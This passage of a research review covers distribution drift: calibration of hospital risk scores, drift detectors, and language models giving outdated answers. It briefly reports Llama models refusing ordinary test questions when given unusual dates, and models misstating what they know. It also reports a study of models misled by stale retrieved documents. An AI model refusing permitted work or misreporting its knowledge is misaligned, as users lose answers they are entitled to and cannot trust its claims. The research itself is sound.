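The proof uses two facts. The best test between two distributions at distance d has a balanced accuracy of ½ (1 + d), and calculating scores from inputs with a fixed formula can't increase that distance. The same bound applies to a monitor that follows the scores over many days, with δ measured for the whole sequence of inputs. However, the theorem no longer applies in this form if someone refits the classifier to new labels, because the classifier's outputs can then reflect the change. Sanderink doesn't claim that the basic limit is new, since research on data streams has long distinguished changes in p(x) from changes in p(y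 | x).

Sanderink also tested the limit on batches of 10,000 small photographs, measuring AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen batch with a problem gets a higher score than a randomly chosen batch without one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. The average uncertainty score had an AUROC of 0.955 when the photographs were corrupted versions of the originals, and exactly 0.500 when only the labels changed. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) similarly reports exactly zero change in every label-free indicator in both of its test domains. The 0.500 and the zero change were inevitable because identical inputs produce identical scores. They illustrate the theorem but don't show how often such changes happen in practice.

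In Sanderink's main test, which used real market changes, one model ranked up to 100 US shares by expected return and a second predicted how wrong each share's ranking would be. These predictions were somewhat informative about individual shares, but their average over all shares barely identified the days when the ranking failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A monitor based mainly on the ranking's past success, which it could measure only after 20 trading days, reached 0.72. But in the simulation, suspending trading when the monitor signalled a failure and capping the most uncertain positions lowered the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, from 2.73 to 1.88.

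### Hospital risk scores

Clinical researchers distinguish a score's calibration, or how closely its stated risks match the true ones, from its discrimination, or how well it ranks patients. They usually measure discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a random patient who had the event received a higher stated risk than a random patient who did not. If every stated risk is twice the true one, the ranking and the AUROC are the same as they would be with correct risks, but a doctor reads "20 per cent" for a patient whose true risk is 10 per cent.

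In an influential early study, *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) fitted models, including logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, to data on patients admitted to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003 and tested them on admissions up to 2012. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* summarizes the results, reporting that AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75 but every model increasingly overestimated the risk. Over the same period, the share of patients who developed the injury fell from 7.7 to 6.2 per cent, even though patients were older on admission and more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes.

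The same paper describes a larger discrepancy in EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. The data cover 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011.

| | Start of the period | End of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted mortality | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Observed mortality | 4.1% | 2.8% |

The predictions were 1.4 times too high at the start and 2.7 times too high at the end. A fixed score's average prediction can change only if its inputs change, so the patients' recorded risk factors must have worsened on the whole. Someone monitoring the scores without data on deaths could have detected a change, but the scores alone would have made mortality appear to be rising.

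The choice of model makes some difference, but findings differ on which kind is more stable. In *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2018) repeated the comparison for deaths within 30 days, with seven kinds of model fitted to admissions from 2006. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, which covers both outcomes, reports that the calibration of random forests and neural networks drifted less than that of regressions. A later review, *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, reports that logistic regression often stays well calibrated when data shift, and cites a study of hospital readmissions in which it did better than random forests and neural networks. But the review also includes a study of dialysis patients in which logistic regression was badly miscalibrated.

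Calibration can also fail when the patients look much the same as before. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* tested an unmodified model on 152 later patients. Neither the six predictors nor the frequency of the outcome differed significantly from those of the 928 earlier patients, and AUROC was still 0.88. The relation between stated and actual risk, however, was

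log-odds of actual risk = −1.23 + 0.58 × log-odds of stated risk

where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). A perfect model would have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Under the fitted relation, a stated risk of 90 per cent corresponds to an actual risk of about 51 per cent. This resembles the case in which only the labels change, but it isn't clear evidence of drift. A slope well below 1 is also typical of a model that was overfitted from the start, and 152 patients are too few to rule out moderate changes in the inputs.

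### Benchmarks split by date

Researchers often test a classifier on randomly selected examples from the same years as its training data, which hides the effect of time. In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) instead trained models on earlier data and tested them on later data. The six tasks were classifying school yearbook portraits by gender, satellite images by land use, news headlines by topic and research papers by field, and predicting readmission and death among hospital patients.

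The table compares performance on held-out examples from the training period with performance on later examples. The first two columns show ordinary training on all the earlier data at once. The last column shows fine-tuning, which trains on one period after another, so the newest data have the most influence. Figures are percentages correct, except for hospital deaths, where they are AUROC times 100.

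| Task | Same period | Later period | Later period, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 | 82.0 |
| Land use | 58.1 | 54.1 | 44.3 |
| Hospital readmission | 73.0 | 61.3 | 62.2 |
| Hospital deaths | 90.9 | 72.9 | 63.4 |
| News topics | 79.4 | 70.4 | 69.6 |
| Research fields | 53.8 | 45.9 | 50.3 |

Performance dropped by 4 to 18 points. These figures don't show how common such drops are, because Yao and colleagues chose datasets for their substantial drops. The drop also didn't always grow with time. Models trained on yearbook portraits from before 1970 did better on portraits from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s.

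Favouring recent data clearly improved predictions of research fields, but it lowered scores by about 10 points on both land use and hospital deaths. Older examples can still be informative, as they were for the robots that needed many records. Yao and colleagues tested 13 methods, including several designed to find patterns that hold across periods, and none was consistently better than ordinary training.

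The tasks include both kinds of change. In portraits, the inputs change as hairstyles and clothes change. In research paper titles, the meaning of some inputs changes as well. Yao and colleagues note that the phrase "neural network attack" was once popular mainly in computer security and later became more common in machine learning. A classifier trained on older titles could confidently assign a new one to the wrong field. But the main comparison measures accuracy and ranking, so it doesn't show how much the models' confidence fell along with their performance.

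### Uncertainty as an alarm for drift

When the inputs do change, a classifier's uncertainty may rise before any labels arrive. Baier and colleagues used this idea to build a detector called Uncertainty Drift Detection (UDD). It runs the network many times on each input, switching off a different random part each time (Monte Carlo dropout), and averages the resulting probabilities. Its uncertainty score for a classification is the entropy of that average, which is highest when all labels are equally probable.

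A second algorithm, ADWIN, splits a window of recent scores into an older and a newer part and raises an alarm if their averages differ too much. The program then requests correct labels for the most recent cases, numbering 1 per cent of the whole stream, and retrains the network on them and the original training data.

On two artificial datasets, UDD found every change that affected the outcomes and raised no false alarms. It needed about 133 cases on average to detect a change in one dataset and 247 in the other. A detector that tested each input variable separately needed only 66 and 50, but it raised 17 and 11 false alarms and also reacted to changes that didn't affect the outcomes. The test favoured UDD because Baier and colleagues created the changes by altering the inputs and tuned UDD's sensitivity on data that contained a drift.

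For real data the dates of the changes are unknown, so the researchers measured how well the network predicted when UDD chose the retraining times. They compared this with retraining it the same number of times at equal intervals, and with using an ADWIN detector that monitored the network's errors and therefore needed every label. Winter, Jourdan and colleagues later tested five uncertainty estimates on seven of the same datasets in *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023). To check the timing of the alarms, they used SWAG, which samples many plausible versions of a network's parameters.

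The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random guesses. The insect data come from sensors that identify flying insects at changing temperatures.

| Data | Baier: equal intervals | Baier: uncertainty | Baier: errors | Winter: equal intervals | Winter: uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insects, sudden change | 0.475 | 0.516 | 0.497 | 0.459 | 0.514 |
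| Insects, gradual change | 0.211 | 0.242 | 0.251 | 0.301 | 0.301 |
| Insects, gradual and sudden | 0.483 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.483 | 0.445 |
| Insects, recurring change | 0.197 | 0.208 | 0.239 | 0.344 | 0.302 |
| Network attacks | 0.873 | 0.964 | 0.984 | not tested | not tested |
| Gas sensors | 0.469 | 0.484 | 0.480 | 0.387 | 0.460 |
| Electricity prices | 0.362 | 0.436 | 0.471 | 0.346 | 0.419 |
| Webcam in Venice | 0.561 | 0.583 | 0.600 | 0.555 | 0.540 |

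In Baier and colleagues' tests, uncertainty was a better guide than a fixed schedule on all eight of these datasets and on two others, on air quality and bicycle hire. Winter and colleagues' results were less favourable, with the uncertainty alarm clearly beating the fixed schedule on three datasets, clearly losing on two, and showing little or no difference on the other two.

Monitoring uncertainty (UDD) gave better predictions than monitoring errors on four of Baier and colleagues' ten datasets and worse ones on six. That is a good result for UDD, which needs labels only after an alarm. The comparison also favours error monitoring because it retrained more often, 319 times on the eight datasets in the table, compared with 131 for UDD.

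Better calibration did not make the alarm more reliable. SWAG was the best calibrated of the five estimates on nearly all of Winter and colleagues' datasets, but the entropy of a single ordinary network's output worked about as well for deciding when to retrain and took less computation. The alarm depends only on whether the average score changes, so a score that is always 10 points too confident can work as well as a calibrated one.

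Baier and colleagues acknowledge that UDD cannot detect a change in the labels alone. They assume that the inputs also change in most real settings, but they do not measure how often this happens. Their datasets are limited evidence for this assumption because many involve sensors, weather or light, where a change in conditions directly affects the inputs. A new hospital treatment or a revised legal definition could change the outcomes with much less effect on the inputs.

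*On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) proposed tracking changes in p(y | x) without labels, which can work only where the inputs change as well. In *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* (2024), Lu, Lu and colleagues monitor an index derived from the classifier's prediction uncertainty. They argue that it can reveal drift while the error rate is still constant. This is plausible if, for example, a classifier remains right in 95 per cent of cases but its confidence falls from 95 to 80 per cent. However, *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) cautions that such signals depend on the model and may miss changes in the process that generates the data.

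### Recalibration and retraining

Recalibration adjusts a classifier's stated probabilities but leaves the rest of the model alone. A common form uses the relation from the thirst study:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The simplest version changes only the intercept a, which shifts every prediction up or down. At the end of the period, the odds of the observed mortality were about 0.35 times the odds of EuroSCORE's average predicted mortality. Multiplying every patient's predicted odds by 0.35 would lower a stated risk of 20 per cent to about 8 per cent. This correction is rough, because the average corrected risk may not exactly match the observed mortality.

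Adjusting the slope b as well corrects predictions that are too extreme or too cautious. Fitting both the intercept and the slope to held-out outcomes is called Platt scaling, which *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* recommends for small datasets. *Learning from drops* advises changing the intercept or the slope when a model still ranks patients well, and re-estimating the effects of individual predictors when their relation to the outcome has changed substantially. Updates that estimate more parameters require more data.

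Recalibrating the classifier with the flipped labels can correct its confidence but can't restore its accuracy. If the flips are random, lowering its confidence from 95 to 68 per cent makes it calibrated again. Retraining could not raise its accuracy above 70 per cent, because the flips are noise and nothing in the inputs indicates which labels have flipped.

But suppose the flipped 30 per cent are all cases of one recognizable type, because someone has reversed the definitions of the two classes for that type. Accuracy and average confidence are the same as with random flips, and recalibration again assigns 68 per cent confidence to every case. That figure matches the average accuracy but is wrong for each case, since the classifier is right 95 per cent of the time on the other types and 5 per cent of the time on this one. Retraining on enough new labels could restore 95 per cent accuracy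 on all types.

Intensive care data from Silesia, Poland, resemble the simpler situation. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* examined a registry covering 2010 to 2020. After adjustment for other variables, 15 of 37 associations between patient characteristics and death differed significantly between earlier and later years. A model kept its discrimination on later patients and its calibration slope stayed near 1, but its intercept moved. The changes in individual associations had partly cancelled out, so adjusting the model's overall level of risk would have corrected most of the error.

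*Emerging algorithmic bias* followed three models of outcomes after surgery from 2014 to 2023 and updated each one when monitoring showed that its calibration had deteriorated. The model for deaths was updated twice, the one for pneumonia four times and the one for readmission six times. The updates stabilized the calibration of the first two models but did not restore their accuracy, while the readmission model regained both calibration and accuracy. The differing numbers of updates support the advice of Davis and colleagues to update models when their performance changes quickly instead of relying only on yearly or half-yearly schedules.

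Where outcomes arrive soon, a model can instead be retrained often. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulated several retraining schedules for a model that predicts which children will need a hospital bed. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1.

| Measure (0 is ideal) | Retrained weekly | Never retrained |
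|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.113 | 0.123 |
| Average calibration error | 0.031 | 0.052 |
| Calibration intercept | 0.034 | 0.321 |

Weekly retraining improved the Brier score only modestly but nearly eliminated the error in the intercept. With a slope of 1, an intercept of 0.321 means the actual odds of admission are about 1.4 times the stated odds. The difference may hardly matter for one child, but the errors add up if a hospital uses the probabilities to plan how many beds it will need.

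### Fresh labels and the cost of delay

A few correct labels can reveal a change that no amount of unlabelled data would. Suppose an expert labels 20 random cases and the program raises an alarm if the classifier got at least four wrong. At 95 per cent accuracy, chance alone sets off the alarm in about 1.6 per cent of such checks, compared with about 92 per cent of checks that raise it at 68 per cent accuracy.

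Smaller changes require many more labels to detect. A hospital would need the outcomes of about 2,300 patients to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, that the rate of kidney injury has fallen from 7.7 to 6.2 per cent. A large hospital system collects that many quickly, but a small ward may take years, and the rate may change again in the meantime.

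It also matters which cases are labeled. An expert who labels only the cases the classifier is unsure about learns little about the others, and drift can make the classifier wrong on those without lowering its confidence. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) warns that methods which use a particular metric to decide what to label are vulnerable to changes in the data and in the model. A random sample avoids this problem, though it uses some labels on easy cases.

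In many applications, the correct labels arrive late. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) describes monitoring a model's performance as impractical when this delay is long. Suppose the classifier with the flipped labels handles 100 cases a day and each correct label arrives after 30 days. Its accuracy has dropped by 27 points, so it makes about 810 additional errors before the first label for a case after the change arrives. Twenty such labels are then available within hours, so nearly all the additional errors occur during the 30-day wait.

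Under gradual drift, delay also makes corrections less accurate. For the example sensor, whose value rises by 0.01 per step, the best window was 27 readings, with a total error of 0.238. If each reading arrives 30 steps late, the drift error grows by 0.30 for every window. The best window shrinks to 16 readings, the total error rises to 0.459, and the nominal 95 per cent interval covers the true value only about 66 per cent of the time. A hospital that recalibrates a score with last year's outcomes faces the same problem.

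Early partial outcomes can shorten the wait. Sanderink's ranking model predicts returns over 20 trading days, but returns from the first part of that period already give some evidence of whether the ranking works. In the simulation, a monitor that used these partial returns raised the alarm a median of 25 trading days earlier than the monitor that used a moving average of completed results. A hospital could similarly use complications in the first week as early evidence about deaths within 30 days. This works only while the early outcome keeps its relation to the final one, and that relation can drift too.

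## Language models answering about a changed world

A language model's training data ends at a date called the training cutoff, but people keep using the model for months or years afterward. Like the classifiers in the previous section, it returns the same probabilities for the same question until someone changes the model or adds information to the question. If a football club appoints a new coach after the cutoff, the model still gives the same answer about who coaches the club, with the same confidence.

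The wording of a question determines whether drift can make a model's answer wrong. A model that learned the right answer to "Who coaches the club?" can later be wrong because the club has changed coaches. The answer to "What was inflation in June 2026?" is fixed, so drift cannot cause an error, but a model with an earlier cutoff may still get it wrong because its training data did not include the figure.

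### Token probabilities, repeated answers and stated percentages

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives one measure of confidence. If a coach's surname has two tokens with probabilities 0.98 and 0.97, the model's confidence in the name is about 0.95. A related measure is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is low when one token has most of the probability.

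Another method is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and check how often the answers agree. Semantic entropy is a version of this method that groups answers with the same meaning. A user can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

Token probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, and stated percentages all depend on text from before the cutoff. Training adjusts the token probabilities to match the training documents. Repeated answers are sampled from those probabilities, so their agreement is no more evidence that an answer is current than agreement among networks trained on the same outdated data. A stated percentage is generated text, and *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that it may reflect learned rhetoric rather than internal uncertainty. That study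 also excludes claims whose truth changes over time, so its findings on calibration do not extend to outdated facts.

### How old documents produce confidence

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 pages that name a club's coach, and the model simply reproduces the proportions it finds there.

| When the coach changed | Pages naming the old and new coach | Confidence in the old coach |
|---|---|---|
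| Halfway through the period covered | 500 and 500 | 50% |
| Shortly before the cutoff | 980 and 20 | 98% |
| After the cutoff | 1,000 and 0 | 100% |

Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, call the effect in the first row averaging. Training usually ignores the dates of documents, so conflicting pages lower the model's confidence in every answer. Its confidence is therefore lowest when its data include the change and highest when the change came too late to be included. Real models also use clues about dates in the text, so their confidence doesn't follow the proportions exactly. But another 1,000 old pages with the same name would still only strengthen the outdated answer.

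To see the effect on calibration, suppose a model is 95 per cent confident about each of a set of facts and is right about 95 per cent of them at its cutoff. Each year, 20 per cent of the facts change, and none changes back. After two years, 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent are still as they were, so the model is right about

0.95 × 0.64 = 0.61

or 61 per cent of them. (This ignores the few wrong answers that a change might make right.) Its confidence is still 95 per cent. Of the 39 points of error, 34 are due to drift and 5 were there from the start. After five years, it is right about only 31 per cent.

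In principle, one could correct the confidence with the formula

corrected confidence = confidence at the cutoff × (1 − yearly rate of change)^years since the cutoff

Correcting a language model's confidence for drift requires knowing when its training data ends, today's date and how quickly the particular fact tends to change. An average rate across facts is not enough. If a model's answer about who coaches a team had a 95 per cent chance of being right when the data ended, and coaches have a 40 per cent chance of leaving each year, the corrected confidence after two years is 34 per cent. For an answer about a capital city that started at the same confidence, it should stay near 95 per cent.

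### Early measurements

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how well language models predict text written after their training data. They trained a model with 287 million parameters on text up to September 2017 and tested it on text from 2018 and 2019. A control model had the same design and the same amount of training text, but some of that text came from the test period. The table gives perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next word. A model that guessed at random among 20 equally likely words would have a perplexity of 20.

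| Test text | Control model | Model trained on older text | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6% |
| A larger news collection | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16% |
| Abstracts of scientific papers | 21.38 | 23.07 | 8% |

The gap widened with time and grew fastest for names and numbers. A larger model did not solve the problem, since a model with more recent data could outperform one 60 per cent larger.

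Because the two models had equally large training sets, the gap measures the effect of time rather than a shortage of data. But it reflects both changed facts and new subjects. On words that had recently become common, such as "Novichok", the older model's perplexity was about 110. A model can fail to predict a new word without having learned anything that is now outdated. Perplexity also doesn't show how confident the model was in the words it predicted instead.

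Dhingra and colleagues examined confidence more directly, by asking models 86 questions about the future. Some had answers that change often, such as the host city of a yearly basketball game, and others had answers that should never change, such as the location of Seattle's Space Needle. One baseline model's entropy was low and constant for all the questions, no matter how far in the future they were set. Models trained on news from every year between 2010 and 2018 were less certain about later years, and least certain about the facts that change most often.

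This is roughly what the correction formula would require, but the evidence is weak. The researchers wrote the questions themselves, and they note that entropy also depends on the number of possible answers. A question with many plausible cities as answers can have higher entropy than one with few, even if their answers are equally likely to change.

### Confidence in outdated answers

*LLMLagBench* (2025) describes a model that gave health guidance based on outdated, less protective thresholds, with no sign that its knowledge might be out of date. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested how common such confidence is by asking six open models 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, company chairs and owners, and comparing the answers with dated records up to April 2026. The models had between 2 and 9 billion parameters and cutoffs between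 September 2022 and June 2024.

With the records, the researchers can classify a wrong answer about a changed fact as stale recall if the person named once held the post, or as confabulation if that person never held it.

| Answer | Average entropy |
|---|---|
| Correct, fact unchanged | 1.12 |
| Stale recall | 1.99 |
| Confabulation | 2.93 |

Stale answers were less certain than correct ones on average, but the two groups' entropies overlapped heavily. A filter set at the 80th percentile of entropy let through 55 per cent of stale answers, ranging from 37 per cent for Llama-3.1 to 72 per cent for Qwen-2.5. About 31 per cent of stale answers were more confident than the median correct answer. If entropy were unrelated to staleness, the overall figures would be about 80 and 50 per cent, so entropy contains some information about staleness, but too little to rely on.

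Elbadry and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty could distinguish changed facts from unchanged ones, regardless of the answer given. Eleven methods, including token entropy and semantic entropy, had average AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. This is a harder test than distinguishing stale answers from correct ones, because models also give wrong and uncertain answers about unchanged facts. The paper concludes that any method based on uncertainty or correctness is by construction unable to detect drift. That conclusion is too strong, given the difference in average entropy.

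The category of stale recall doesn't isolate drift error either. One of the study's examples is Llama-2's answer that Thomas Tuchel coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. Tuchel left the club in December 2020, almost two years before the model's cutoff, so the answer was already wrong when the training data ended. Its answer that Tom Wolf governs Pennsylvania in 2024 is a clearer example of drift error, because Wolf was still governor at the cutoff, but that answer is in a separate category. The 55 per cent therefore seems to include answers that were already wrong at the cutoff as well as errors caused by later changes.

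A different kind of detector did much better. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on a model's internal activations, using labels for which facts had changed since the model's training cutoff. On facts it had not trained on, the probe reached an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.95. The probe can learn from the labels which kinds of facts tend to change; for example, coaches change more often than owners. It can't have found the changes themselves in the activations, because the model was trained before they happened.

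To rule out explanations based on the question alone, the researchers asked pairs of models with different cutoffs the same questions about facts that had changed between those cutoffs. The probe for the older model gave the higher score in 97.5 to 99.8 per cent of comparisons. Each probe might still be responding to how the year in the question compares with its model's training period, and the researchers found that probes do use such a cue when their training examples include years before the cutoff.

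### Where a model's knowledge ends

Developers usually publish a model's cutoff date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains that this date is meant to tell users when answers may become unreliable, not to guarantee that the model has learned nothing about later events. The paper's example of GPT-4o indicates that a model may have learned about events up to a few months after its stated cutoff.

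A model's knowledge can also end much earlier than its stated cutoff. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested four large models on 2,226 dated facts about US inflation, interest rates, share prices and similar figures from 1999 to 2026. The main accuracy score excludes figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value, and chance accuracy is about 27 per cent. Llama-3.3-70B's stated cutoff is December 2023, but its accuracy fell to chance on facts dated after mid-2021.

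An error in the cutoff date changes the corrected confidence. In December 2025, the stated cutoff is two years old, so a fact with a 20 per cent yearly rate of change would get a corrected confidence of 61 per cent. If the model's knowledge of that fact actually ended in mid-2021, the corrected confidence should be 35 per cent. Knowledge of prominent facts may extend past mid-2021, though, because the names of national leaders are easier to memorize than monthly statistics.

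A model's knowledge also tends to taper off rather than stop at one date. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that accuracy on current medical guidelines declined gradually, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. A plausible reason is that people keep writing about a guideline for years after its release, so the training data contains the fewest documents about the most recent ones.

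Asking a model whether it knows a fact doesn't reliably show whether it does. In a second test, Qian and colleagues paired every possible answer with a statement that the model knew the value or that it was guessing. GPT-5 claimed to know 38 per cent of the facts, but got 76 per cent right in the main test. It was right about 61 per cent of the facts it had claimed not to know. Llama-3.3-70B overstated its knowledge of recent facts, claiming to know some from as late as early 2023, up to seven quarters after its measured knowledge ended.

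These results concern ignorance rather than drift error, because the researchers scored answers against the inflation rate first published for a particular month, which doesn't change later. They show that a model's claims are a poor guide to where its data end, but they don't show how confident it is in answers that have become outdated.

### Today's date

A program can insert today's date into the instructions a model receives before the user's question. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested how far such a date affects a model's behaviour. They measured the year a model treats as the present in two ways. They asked the model what year it was, and they checked which verb tense it preferred after phrases such as "In 1960 there", with the year varied. In the second measure, the implied present is the first year for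 which the model prefers "is" or "will" to "was".

In 13 models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, the year implied by their verb tenses differed from the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average. In instruction-following models, inserting a different date changed the year named in 94.6 per cent of 351 cases, but changed the year implied by the tenses in only 1.7 per cent. The study shows that a model can name the right year while part of its behaviour stays tied to its training data. It doesn't show directly that models fail to discount old facts, because verb tense is not a measure of confidence.

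Qian and colleagues found something similar. When they told GPT-5 to answer as if it were the month before the figure in question, its claims of prior knowledge fell from 39 to 1 per cent, but its accuracy hardly changed because it was still using the same knowledge.

Giving a model a date can also cause needless doubt. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) varied the date given to several families of models before standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. The scores of two Llama models fell by at least 10 percentage points in 18 combinations of date and test. In those cases, the models refused to answer or questioned the date in 11 to 52 per cent of responses. The dates included implausible ones such as 1941. The answer to a school mathematics problem is the same in any year, so these losses are neither drift error nor ignorance. The other model families showed no such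 loss from refusals.

### How quickly a fact changes

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, tested whether models can tell questions whose answers last from questions whose answers can change. They collected 4,757 questions, mostly from users of a chat assistant, and asked 12 models to classify those in the test set. The table gives F1 scores averaged over seven languages. F1 combines how many questions of each kind a model finds with how often its labels are right. Random guessing scores 0.637.

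| Classifier | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.875 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.874 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.807 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.674 |
| Small model trained for this task | 0.906 |

The better models could therefore usually recognize a changeable question when asked. But their uncertainty about an answer was only weakly related to whether the question was changeable. On 400 questions, half of them changeable, the correlation between uncertainty and changeability ranged from 0.17 to 0.35 across the 11 open models. A correlation of 0.35 accounts for about 12 per cent of the variance. Llama 3.1 70B, the best of the general models at recognizing changeable questions, had correlations of only 0.20 and 0.21.

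Even this weak correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the models allow for change. Questions about current statistics or minor officials may be harder, or the training documents may contain conflicting answers from different years. To separate these explanations, a study would have to compare changeable and lasting facts that a model had learned equally well by its training cutoff.

Pletenev and colleagues also tested whether adding an estimate of changeability helps predict which answers are wrong. On one set of questions, it raised the AUROC of an entropy measure from 0.56 to 0.70, but on another it lowered the AUROC of a similar measure from 0.61 to 0.56.

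Outdated reference answers complicate tests of calibration. Natural Questions, a widely used dataset published in 2019, includes a question about which city will host the next Winter Olympics, with Beijing as the answer. In 2025 the right answer was Milan. A test that still uses the old answer marks outdated replies correct and current ones wrong, so it can make a model that is confident in old facts look well calibrated.

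### Dates in the training data

Dhingra and colleagues put the year at the start of each training example. A sentence from 2014 began with "year: 2014", so the model could store several coaches for the same club, each with a date. With time as an input, old data remain valid for their own period, as they do in Gaussian processes with time-aware kernels. The researchers compared this model with one trained on the same news without dates. They scored both models from 0 to 100 on completing statements whose answers change over time.

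| Model | 2010–2018 | 2019–2020, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Without dates | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| With dates | 29.6 | 22.2 |

Neither model predicted the facts that changed after training. The dated model did better in 2019 and 2020 because it kept more of the answers that had not changed. Training with dates thus reduced confusion between periods but not the error caused by drift. It also helped with confidence: as the year in the question moved from 2019 to 2029, the dated model's confidence in its 2018 answer fell faster for facts that had changed before than for facts with a single answer throughout.

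A publication date is only a rough guide to when a statement was true, because an article from 2018 may describe events from 1990. Only about 4 per cent of the sentences in the news data named a year between 2010 and 2018. A more recent system, *TiMoE* (2025), trains separate parts of a model, called experts, on data from different periods and switches off those trained on data from after the question's date. It was about 3 per cent more accurate on dated questions than models of similar size. Switching off later experts keeps later facts out of answers about the past, but doesn't supply facts from after the last expert's training.

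A language model can learn what has changed only from newer data. Dhingra and colleagues took a model trained on text labelled by year and continued training it on an equal mix of news from 2019 and from earlier years. After 10,000 steps it matched a model retrained from scratch for 300,000 steps. Models that continued training on only the 2019 news forgot older facts. Lazaridou and colleagues updated their model continually while it read the test articles. This lowered its perplexity on newly common words from 110 to 66, but its overall perplexity on news fell only from 22.45 to 22.17.

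### Editing facts

Editing methods change a model's parameters so that it gives a new answer to a particular question, without retraining it on a large body of text. Before using them, someone has to find out which facts have changed. If 20 per cent of facts changed each year, keeping 100,000 facts current would take about 20,000 edits annually. Pletenev and colleagues note that existing update techniques have trouble with large-scale changes and can introduce false statements.

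An edit may also affect only one expression of a fact. Van Adrichem and colleagues edited the current year in eight models. Edits aimed at verb tense moved the implied year to within six years of the target but barely changed the year the models named. This may be an unusually hard case, because the current year affects much more of a model's language than a coach's name. The result is still a reason to test an edited fact with several kinds of question.

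### Search at answer time

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches for relevant documents and adds them to the question. This can correct an outdated answer without changing the model, as long as the program searches at the right time and finds a current document, and the model uses it.

Some programs search only when the model is uncertain. This saves computation, but the program doesn't search when the model is confident in an outdated answer. A program that used the entropy filter from the study by Elbadry and colleagues to decide when to search would skip the search for 55 per cent of stale answers. Searching whenever the answer to a question can change over time would avoid this dependence on confidence.

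An outdated model can also fail to connect a question with the right document. Dhingra and colleagues give the example of a question about countries affected by the 2020 hurricane season. A useful passage might mention only damage in Nicaragua from "Iota", which a model trained before 2020 would not recognize as a hurricane.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, studied what happens when a model's search returns an outdated document. They collected 317 reversals of official guidance in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, which had required courts to defer to federal agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. The researchers counted an error only if the model had answered correctly without the document, which separates errors caused by the outdated document from those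 caused by gaps in the model's knowledge.

In one comparison, the outdated document was a single line with a year and the old recommendation. For each model, the table gives the share of about 50 previously correct answers that became wrong.

| Instruction | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 37% |
| Follow the document if it conflicts with prior knowledge | 66% | 75% |

With the instruction, the share ranged from 17 to 91 per cent across four models and four subjects, and was lowest for software. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 answered at least 92 per cent of the questions correctly without a document. Adding one outdated document changed 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

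The models rarely made the opposite mistake of preferring their memory to a newer document, and they followed up-to-date documents in 97 to 100 per cent of trials. But each trial used a short document with one clear recommendation, while a real search may return long pages that disagree. The same tendency to follow documents also explains the problem with old ones, because the models gave too little weight to whether a document still applied.

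Dates alone helped only a little. For 50 of the reversals, the researchers showed models the same old document but changed the date on which they were supposed to answer. The models should have followed the document while it was valid and rejected it afterwards. When the text also stated when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched answers correctly in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Guideline writers rarely know when their advice will be withdrawn, so someone has to add the end date later.

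A program can also rank search results by both relevance and date. In sets of one current and two outdated documents, this reduced the harmful effect by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could move outdated documents up the ranking. This method treats older information as less reliable even if the fact has not changed, as a fading-memory filter does.

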